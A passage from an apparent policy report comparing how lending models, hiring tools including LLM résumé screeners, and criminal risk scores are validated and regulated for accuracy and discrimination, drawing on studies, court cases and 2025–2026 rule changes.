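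Refusal can also protect people, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than before. But evidence that the model predicts default accurately does not show how many good applicants it is acceptable to refuse to avoid one default. The lender sets that ratio based on profit. Bank guidance does not limit this choice, because it is meant to protect banks. The 2011 guidance defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences" from decisions based on wrong or misused models, and its examples were harms to the bank. The 2026 guidance narrowed this to "adverse financial consequences". Applicants depend instead on two other sets of rules, one on reasons for refusal and one on discrimination.

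### Reasons for refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. This *adverse-action notice* must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or explain how to request them. A lender cannot simply answer that the applicant's score was too low.

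In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, took the position that lenders must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes the decision. The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, but the duty itself comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The CFPB did not change the notice rules when it rewrote other parts of Regulation B in 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rewrite.

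Giving true reasons for a refusal is hard because the main reason can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose an applicant earns 20 points for low card balances and 10 for length of credit history. Applicants who only just qualified average 45 and 30, so card balances are the main reason for refusal (25 points short, against 20). Applicants as a whole average 40 and 35, which makes short history the main reason (25 points short, against 20). Regulation B's official commentary accepts both methods. The notice can list both reasons when there are only two inputs, but with several hundred, the choice of method affects which few reasons the applicant sees. In January 2025 the CFPB wanted lenders to test and validate the reasons they gave, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025).

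Device regulation has nothing that would replace these notices, because labeling is written for the tool's user and not for the person it assesses.

### Discrimination law since April 2026

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means basing a decision on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A model that predicts default but does not use an applicant's race as an input can still have a disparate impact if, for example, it approves 600 of every 1,000 white applicants and 450 of every 1,000 Black applicants.

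For almost 50 years, Regulation B recognized claims of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. A lender whose practices had a disparate impact had to show a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 after the agency received about 64,500 comments, ended this requirement. Since July 21, 2026, the regulation has provided that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. Using a neutral factor as a deliberate stand-in for race remains illegal.

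The CFPB argues that the text of ECOA lacks the language about effects that courts have found in other discrimination laws, and that the old rule rested only on legislative history. Opponents reply that this history is unusually clear. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and Congress later amended the Act several times without removing disparate impact. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. A rejected applicant can therefore still bring such a claim, but has to persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong.

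Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement on behalf of the plaintiffs' lawyers. Neither court appears to have ruled yet.

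The rule does not govern every loan. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims, although the housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on them. Some states allow such claims for other credit too. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that New Jersey adopted its own rule and that the association sued in federal court to block it. The association argues that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids. The lender in the example, which makes personal loans, may now face a disparate-impact test from state authorities in some states but not others.

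The change in supervision may matter more than the change in legal theory. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how lenders test for discrimination. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair-lending team, and they attributed this more to regulators' regular examinations than to lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The researchers recruited through their own contacts, so the interviews don't establish how common each practice is. In spring 2026, the CFPB told Congress that it no longer uses disparate impact in supervision or enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). If the interviewees are right about what motivates lenders, some lenders will test less even if the courts restore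 the old rule.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can predict default almost equally well and still approve different people. Lenders that find a disparity may therefore look for a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that serves the same business purpose but has a smaller gap between groups. They usually begin with the ratio of approval rates, which is 450 ÷ 600, or 0.75, in the example. Because lenders are generally not allowed to ask personal-loan applicants about race, many estimate it from surnames and addresses, which adds error to the ratio.

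Most interviewees used a simple search in which they removed one input at a time, retrained the model and checked whether the gap narrowed. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. Many lenders keep race data away from developers because they fear disparate-treatment claims. One engineer said developers would be told to change a model without seeing the analysis that showed what was wrong with it.

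Critics have objected that such a search could go on forever, because the next model might always be fairer. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) tested this on public credit and housing data by retraining models repeatedly with random variations. After about 60 models, each further one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. They also devised a stopping rule that lets a lender show a court that, with high probability, more retraining would hardly help. This answers the objection for random retraining, but a lender might still find a fairer model by using new inputs or a different kind of model.

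The harder dispute is over how much accuracy a lender should give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) points out that courts and regulators have described the alternative as "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or merely serving the same purpose. Suppose an alternative model raises approvals from 450 to 510 of every 1,000 Black applicants and leaves approvals of white applicants at 600, while its KS falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A vendor whom Black and colleagues interviewed said some modelers would reject it. Yet the fall in KS is 2%, and the same vendor noted that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it.

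The two losses differ slightly, because a lender may tolerate drift to avoid expensive retraining, while choosing a weaker model means accepting the loss from the first day. On a large portfolio, even a 2% loss could be expensive. But the lender can calculate that cost in dollars and compare it with the 60 additional approvals, which is more informative than insisting on an equal KS.

In medical device practice, the maker of a sepsis tool states before testing how much sensitivity an update is allowed to lose. A lender could similarly decide, before building candidate models, how much profit it will give up for a given reduction in disparity. It could then confirm the chosen model on new applicants, to remove the bias that comes from picking the best of many. Several interviewees wanted regulators to set such a tolerance, but the CFPB's new rule makes that unlikely at the federal level for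 now.

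## Applying the steps to hiring tools

A lender knows within two years whether an approved borrower has repaid, but an employer has no equally clear way to tell whether it hired the right person. Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reads résumés and ranks applicants for customer-service jobs, and an employer interviews the people near the top. Like the maker of a medical device, the vendor has to state what the tool predicts, and "the best candidates" is too vague to test.

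### What counts as a good hire

Employers have several possible reference standards, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

| Outcome | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor ratings | A manager's opinion of the work | Managers disagree, and a biased manager's ratings bias the test |
| Still employed after a year | Whether the person left | Good workers leave for better jobs, and some people leave because colleagues treat them badly |
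| Calls resolved per day | Output | Depends on the shift and the customers, and ignores quality |
| Past hiring decisions | Whom recruiters chose | Says nothing about the work, and repeats the recruiters' preferences |

Supervisor ratings are the most common measure of job performance. Two supervisors who rate the same employee typically agree only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 (1 would be perfect agreement).

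Past hiring decisions are the easiest data to get, but they are a poor baseline for validating a hiring tool. If recruiters used to reject qualified women, a tool that also rejects them will appear accurate. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) object to using either human ratings or past hires as the baseline, because those judgments may be wrong or biased.

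Some vendors nevertheless train their tools on something close to past hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines the vendor pymetrics, which scored applicants on online games instead of résumés. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. Such a model scores applicants by how closely they resemble those employees. Even if the employer picks only its best workers as examples, the data do not show how anyone else would have performed.

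### How psychologists validate a hiring test

Industrial psychologists, who study people at work, had methods for validating hiring tests long before employers used AI. They rely on three kinds of evidence, and the federal government accepted all three in its 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

- **Content evidence** shows that the test samples the work itself, as a typing test does for a typist.
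- **Criterion evidence** shows that scores correlate with a measure of performance, such as supervisor ratings.
- **Construct evidence** shows that the test measures a trait, such as conscientiousness, and that the trait matters in the job.

A résumé tool could rely on content evidence if it scored only skills that the job requires, such as fluent Spanish for a Spanish-language help line. A learned model may also give weight to hobbies or phrasing, which no job analysis would support. Its vendor therefore needs criterion evidence, the closest equivalent to the clinical validation of a device. In a *predictive* study, the vendor scores applicants and compares the scores with their later performance. In a *concurrent* study, it scores current employees, which is quicker but leaves out everyone the employer turned down.

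Both designs have the selective-labels problem familiar from lending. Psychologists correct for one part of it, called *range restriction*. If an employer hires mostly high scorers, the scores of the people it hires lie close together, and the correlation with performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. The standard correction is

R = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

where r is the correlation among those hired and u is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. If r is 0.20 and applicants' scores vary 1.5 times as widely, R is 0.30 ÷ √1.05, or about 0.29.

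Neither correlation is high. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a tool with a correlation of 0.29 will rank the better of two random applicants higher about 59% of the time. A tool with a correlation of 0.20 will do so about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Vendors may also correct for disagreement between supervisors. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.60, both corrections together raise the observed correlation from 0.20 to 0.37. An employer comparing two tools should therefore ask for the uncorrected figures and the value of u.

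### The dispute over range restriction

The choice of u has changed the field's view of which tests work. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter published a widely used summary that put the corrected correlation with job performance at 0.51 for both tests of general mental ability and structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions. In 2022, Sackett and colleagues re-examined the corrections behind such figures. Earlier researchers had often applied u from predictive studies to concurrent ones as well. Sackett and colleagues argued that range restriction is usually small in concurrent studies, because the employer did not hire those employees on the basis of the test. Without that correction, the estimates fell to 0.31 for mental ability tests and 0.42 for structured interviews.

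Critics, including Oh, Le and Roth in 2023, replied that current employees are a selected group too. Employers often hire on qualities that go with high test scores, and poor performers tend to leave, so uncorrected results underestimate how well the test predicts performance. Sackett's group answered that a correction needs a credible value of u, which most concurrent studies can't provide. In 2024 the group reported a corrected figure of only 0.22 for mental ability tests in studies from this century.

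The true restriction is probably seldom zero, as the critics say, but that does not justify borrowing a large value from a different kind of study. With u at 1.1 instead of 1.5, an observed 0.20 rises only to 0.22. A résumé tool scores every applicant, so its vendor can mostly avoid the problem by calculating u for each job instead of assuming it.

The vendor also needs performance ratings for about 194 hires to have an 80% chance of showing that a true correlation of 0.20 is above zero. An employer that hires 20 customer-service staff a year would take almost ten years to collect that many, so in practice the vendor has to pool results from many employers.

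### The four-fifths rule

Employers more often test for *adverse impact*, a substantially lower selection rate for one protected group than for another. Under a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the résumé tool selects 300 of 1,000 men (30%) and 210 of 1,000 women (21%), the ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70, which is below the 0.80 threshold.

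The employer can then defend the tool by showing that it is valid for the job. If there is no adverse impact, the guidelines don't require a validity study. Under device law, by contrast, FDA expects evidence that a tool works even if nobody suspects it of treating groups differently.

The ratio of selection rates does not measure whether the tool predicts performance. A lottery would pass easily because it would select men and women at nearly equal rates, but it would not predict performance. An accurate tool can fail because the groups had different opportunities in the past. Equal selection rates are also only one of several definitions of fairness, which can conflict.

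Sample size also matters. With 100 men and 100 women instead of 1,000 of each, selection rates of 30% and 21% could easily differ by chance. With 10,000 of each, rates of 30% and 25% give a passing ratio of 0.83, even though chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Agencies and courts therefore usually also consider statistical significance.

Pooling results across jobs can hide adverse impact. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each of two jobs. For the first, a tool selects 60 white and 40 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. For the second, it selects 40 white and 50 Black applicants. The combined selection rates are 50% for white applicants and 45% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which no longer shows the problem in the first job.

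Bommasani and colleagues analyzed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, which the vendor pymetrics scored between 2018 and 2022. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model before use. Overall, it recommended 58.3% of white and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data, its recommendations had a statistically significant adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The analysis relies on the roughly 40% of applicants who reported their race, and the researchers expect it understates the problem.

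The data also show that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none of them, a higher share than chance would predict. No single employer could detect this harm. Applicants had to reuse their game results for 330 days, so similar models scored the same results repeatedly. In a simulation, an applicant would need 25 applications to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

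### The guidelines' federal status

The federal government is withdrawing its support for the Uniform Guidelines. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, an April 2025 executive order directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on adverse impact from AI hiring tools. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact and validation conflicts with Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination. According to the law firm NT Lakis, the office that manages federal personnel then removed references to the guidelines from its own rules on July 31, which has limited effect on private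 employers.

The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines too. Its agenda is a statement of intent and does not itself change the law, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Even after a rescission, applicants would be in a stronger position than borrowers, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. An agency can't remove it by changing a regulation, and applicants can still sue. Rescission would take away the agreed method of measuring adverse impact and validating tests, a method that also helps employers know what to do.

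### Language models as recruiters

Many employers now use general-purpose language models to read résumés, often without adapting them. Since real hiring data offer no good reference standard, Castleman and colleagues built their own. They generated résumés that met the stated requirements of 186 job descriptions, then made pairs by adding or removing one to three relevant qualifications. One applicant in each pair had all the other's qualifications and at least one more, so a sound tool should always prefer that applicant.

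Nine models often failed to choose the better applicant when two résumés differed by a single qualification. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, chose correctly in 87% to 93% of those pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. GPT-4o-mini did so in 50% to 59%. With three differences, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 99% and GPT-4o-mini 86% to 97%. Most errors were refusals to choose, which a recruiter can correct, rather than choices of the weaker applicant. Results were somewhat worse on real résumés. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. Even a perfect score would show only that a model reads qualifications consistently, because the study did not measure whether those qualifications lead to better work.

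In a second experiment, on race and gender, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs (*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was more common among Black or white Americans. The model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favored white-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. Every later model showed either no significant gap or one of up to 3.0 points in favor of Black-sounding names. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favored men, and most later models favored women.

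The racial gaps would all pass the four-fifths rule at any interview rate above about 15%, and even the largest gender gap, 5.8 points, would pass at any rate above about 29%. The rule can therefore miss a model that treats identical applicants differently because of their names. The paired test can't detect a model that ignores names but penalizes something that may be more common in one group, such as gaps in employment.

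The reversal also matters for change control. A vendor that replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4o-mini would have gone from a 2.1-point gap favoring white-sounding names to a 0.6-point gap favoring Black-sounding names, perhaps without telling its customers. The FDA would expect a device maker to compare the new version with the old one before release. A hiring vendor could do the same cheaply by running both models on the same pairs.

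Applicants use language models too, which can affect the ranking. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 500 applicants to ten jobs, and nine of the models score the applications, for 414,000 evaluations. Letters from small models that run free on a laptop scored worst. When weaker applicants had letters from a favored model and stronger applicants had letters from a disfavored one, the worst combination pushed about two of every 25 stronger applicants below weaker ones. The effect was much smaller when the scoring model also saw the résumé than when it saw only the letter. The study counted applicants as stronger if their résumé text was closer to the job description, so it shows that the ranking was distorted but not that good workers were lost. A vendor that tested its tool before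 applicants began using these models should test it again.

### Local Law 144: audits without approval

New York City was the first place to require published bias audits of commercial hiring tools. The city passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and put it into effect in 2023. Under its core provision, quoted in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. An independent auditor must do the audit, which is more than the EU's AI Act requires for hiring tools. But no official approves the tool, and the law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although someone could use that figure in a lawsuit.

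The audit calculates selection or scoring ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. It does not cover age or disability, and it doesn't have to show that the tool predicts anything. An auditor may also use data that a vendor has pooled from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues criticize this practice because pooling concealed adverse impact in their own data.

Few employers have published audits. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. A wider search by Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a report. Employers without one have not necessarily broken the law, which applies only where a tool plays a predominant role in the decision, as the law firm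 Fisher Phillips notes. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters have the main role and publish nothing. An outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city agency found one possible violation among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 among the same companies. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

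Local Law 144 is therefore better evidence about weak scope and enforcement than about audits themselves. FDA can keep a sepsis tool off the market until it has seen the evidence, so the maker has to submit it. In New York, the employer decides whether the law applies, and the city has to find the employers that decided wrongly.

### Vendor or employer

Under Local Law 144, the employer is responsible for the audit, even though the vendor built the tool. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, may shift some of that responsibility to the vendor. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, which includes tools that compare résumés with job postings. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success, and that some rejections came within hours (Dayton's BIN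 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday disputes the plaintiffs' claim that it trains its tools on employers' existing workforces.

The court held that Workday is not an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruits candidates. But Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Workday may be the employers' "agent", since they plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing applicants to it. If that view prevails, a vendor could be liable for a tool's adverse impact even though its customers make the final decisions. The judge dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 the judge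 also allowed claims under California law, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools there.

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want to add nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed both the existing age group and the proposed classes on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), and the hearing is on March 9, 2027. Workday argues that each customer enables and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence whether an employer had enabled a disputed feature (112 employers) or not (nearly 500).

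That last comparison is weak evidence for either side. Employers made about 27 million offers from 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, or one for every 13, so most applicants would have failed with or without AI. It would be better to compare how older applicants did relative to younger ones at employers that had enabled a feature and at employers that had not. The plaintiffs' expert could not examine age because the data the plaintiffs obtained from Workday do not include it.

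Colorado has moved away from imposing duties like those of a device maker. Its 2024 AI Act would have required annual impact assessments, and would have made vendors and users of high-risk systems take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. On May 14, 2026, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Vendors will have to give customers technical documentation. Employers will have to tell people when they use a tool that materially influences a decision, and explain unfavorable results. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

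The law also covers lending, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure*. A lender that uses a model to predict default by Colorado borrowers may therefore owe them notices under state law as well as the federal ones. Neither lenders nor employers will have to show the state that their tools work.

California relies more on liability. Regulations from its Civil Rights Council, in force since October 1, 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools and treat a vendor that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The rules do not require bias testing, but a court can consider whether a company tested, how well it did so, and how it responded to the results. From January 1, 2027, separate privacy rules will require many larger businesses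 to give notice and access rights when they use such tools for hiring decisions.

None of these laws assigns each test to the party that has the data for it. A vendor can pool enough hires to show whether its tool predicts performance, which most employers can't do alone. Selection rates have to be calculated for each position, and the employer knows who applied and whom it interviewed. The vendor should therefore have to validate the tool and retest it after each update, and the employer should have to calculate the ratios for its own jobs and report them to the vendor. Small employers' ratios will be too uncertain to prove much, but a vendor that receives them from hundreds of customers could see whether the tool keeps failing for the same kind of job. Vendors and employers would also need to collect age, sex and race separately from the application and keep them hidden from recruiters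 and the tool.

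## Applying the steps to legal prediction

A court may use a *risk score*, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again, when deciding on bail, a sentence or parole. A misleading score can help put someone in jail. Lawyers, insurers and litigants may instead use a forecast of how a court will rule, for example to decide whether to settle, and a wrong forecast usually costs money.

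### What a risk score predicts

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) has a clear intended use, which is to inform a judge's first decision on bail. Dozens of US jurisdictions use it. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a risk of new violent crime. A local formula then turns the scores and flag into a recommendation.

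The recorded outcome is a weaker reference standard than it looks. The Utah study *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) counted new criminal activity when police arrested or cited someone for an offense that can carry jail, and a failure to appear when the court issued a warrant over a missed date. Both are records of what officials did. Suppose 30% of defendants in each of two neighborhoods commit an offense before trial, but police arrest half of the offenders in one and a third in the other. The recorded rates will be 15% and 10%. A tool that predicted arrests perfectly would rate the first neighborhood as 50% riskier, and a validation study based on the same records would not detect the problem.

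These outcomes are also visible only for people who are free, so risk scores share the selective-labels problem with lending. The gap is only partial here because some defendants pay bail and go home. But someone who has deposited $1,000 with the court may behave differently from someone released on a promise to return.

### How accurate the scores are

COMPAS, the best-known commercial tool, is made by Northpointe (now equivant) and rates defendants from 1 to 10. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) cites a summary of studies that put its predictive validity between 0.50, no better than chance, and 0.73. In a 2010 California study, COMPAS scored 0.70 for reoffending in general but lower for violence. The first Epic model's result in Michigan was also between 0.50 and 0.73.

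Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, asked whether COMPAS predicted rearrest better than ordinary people. They showed each of 400 online participants 50 short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would be arrested again within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS 65%. A simple formula with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which Dressel and Farid described as having 137. Equivant, which makes COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. This corrects the count, but it does not explain why a formula with two inputs did about as well.

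How COMPAS compares with people depends on the test. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) collected 32,250 predictions from 645 participants on four sets of records. They got almost the same result as Dressel and Farid under similar conditions, which included telling participants after each answer whether it was right. Judges rarely get such feedback. For violent rearrests, which occurred in 11% of cases, participants without feedback were right only 60% of the time, compared with 89% for COMPAS.

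But predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence would also have been right 89% of the time. Ranking people by risk is a better test, and the tools still did this better than the participants when both had fuller information. In one set of records, 9% of people returned to prison or jail. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, compared with 74% for an existing tool and 80% for the researchers' own model. The participants were not judges, so the result does not show how far the tools surpass professionals.

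Even that best result is of limited use in deciding whom to lock up. Among 1,000 people, 90 would return, and the riskier 500 would include 72 of them, so about 86% of the riskier half would not return.

Risk scores also need local testing, as sepsis tools do. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the same weights everywhere. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues tested it in Kentucky in *Public safety assessment* (2020), and Zottola, Desmarais and Chen followed with *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (2025). In Dane County, Wisconsin, people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores.

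### When two measures of fairness conflict

A validation report for a risk score should give results by race, as the model card for the sepsis tool does. But two reasonable ways of reading those results can contradict each other. One compares positive predictive value (PPV), here the share of flagged people who are rearrested. The other compares the false-positive rate, the share of people flagged among those who are not rearrested.

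Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the identity that connects them:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's *base rate*, the share who are rearrested, and FNR is the missed-case rate, the share of rearrested people whom the tool did not flag. The identity follows from counting. The tool correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group. If PPV is 0.60, it makes two false flags for every three correct ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the number of people who are not rearrested gives the false-positive rate.

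The table applies this to two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.60 and a missed-case rate of 0.40 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to be rearrested in both groups, but a person who will not be rearrested is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. If the false-positive rate were instead 20% in both groups and the missed-case rate still 40%, 75% of flagged people in group A would be rearrested but only 43% in group B. More data or a different threshold cannot make both the error rates and the rearrest rates among flagged people equal while the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes.

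The dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was largely about which measure of accuracy to compare across racial groups. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared scores with later arrests in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk. Equivant, which makes COMPAS, replied in *Response to ProPublica* that this comparison ignored the groups' different base rates, and that the scores had the same predictive value for both.

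Both findings were correct. Chouldechova put the reoffending rates in the data at 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants. With equal predictive value and equal missed-case rates, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which widened the gap. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported an even larger disparity at the cutoffs the company preferred, so moving the threshold did not help.

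*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building ProPublica's data set had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error inflated the base rates and predictive values but had little effect on the false-positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

The right measure depends on what a flag leads to. A judge who reads a score needs it to mean the same for every defendant, which favors the company's measure. If a flag leads to jail, a false flag does serious harm, and ProPublica's measure shows how often each group is wrongly flagged. If it leads to drug treatment or housing help, a false flag does much less harm. The base rates come from arrests, so unequal policing can produce part of the difference the company used in its defense. A regulator can require both measures, but someone with authority over the courts has to choose between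 them.

### What happened when judges received scores

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk scores a mandatory part of the bail decision. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. A comparison over time cannot rule out every other cause, but the results do not support the hope that risk scores would free many more people without reducing safety.

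Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compared Kentucky with Virginia, where judges receive risk scores at sentencing, and concluded that the effects depend crucially on how judges use the tools. *Judging Risk*, which examined sentencing data and surveyed judges in Virginia, found that use of the scores varied widely and that judges disagreed about whether they belonged in sentencing. In later work, Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges often showed leniency to young defendants despite their high scores. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but many judges also think it makes a defendant less blameworthy.

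The Dane County study, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), provides stronger evidence because it randomized cases. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 but gave it to the court only if the case number ended in an even digit. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge released 705 people in each group on a signature, without requiring money. That was 74% of cases with the score and 75% without it.

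Random assignment also gets around part of the selective-labels problem. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature, so that unknown share cancels out when the groups are compared:

change in error rate = change in (released and offended) − change in (released and did not offend)

In the interim data, 22.4% of cases without the score ended in release followed by new criminal activity, and 52.4% ended in release with no new criminal activity. With the score, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. The error rate therefore fell by about 1.7 percentage points, plus or minus about 7, which is compatible with no change. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) developed this approach and found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions. Automatically following the PSA's recommendation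 would generally have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would not have offended.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results. Court officials responded to the score. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, 45% were released on a signature when officials saw the score and 58% when they did not. But the rate of new criminal activity among all defendants did not differ significantly (28% when officials saw the score and 27% when they did not), and neither did days in jail, missed court dates or measures of racial fairness.

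Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons: the score did not separate high from low risk well in Dane County, and bail seemed to make little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would avoid misconduct under cash bail but not if released on a signature. If so, imposing cash bail on another 100 similar people would prevent misconduct by about five, and even a perfect prediction of who will offend would not identify which five.

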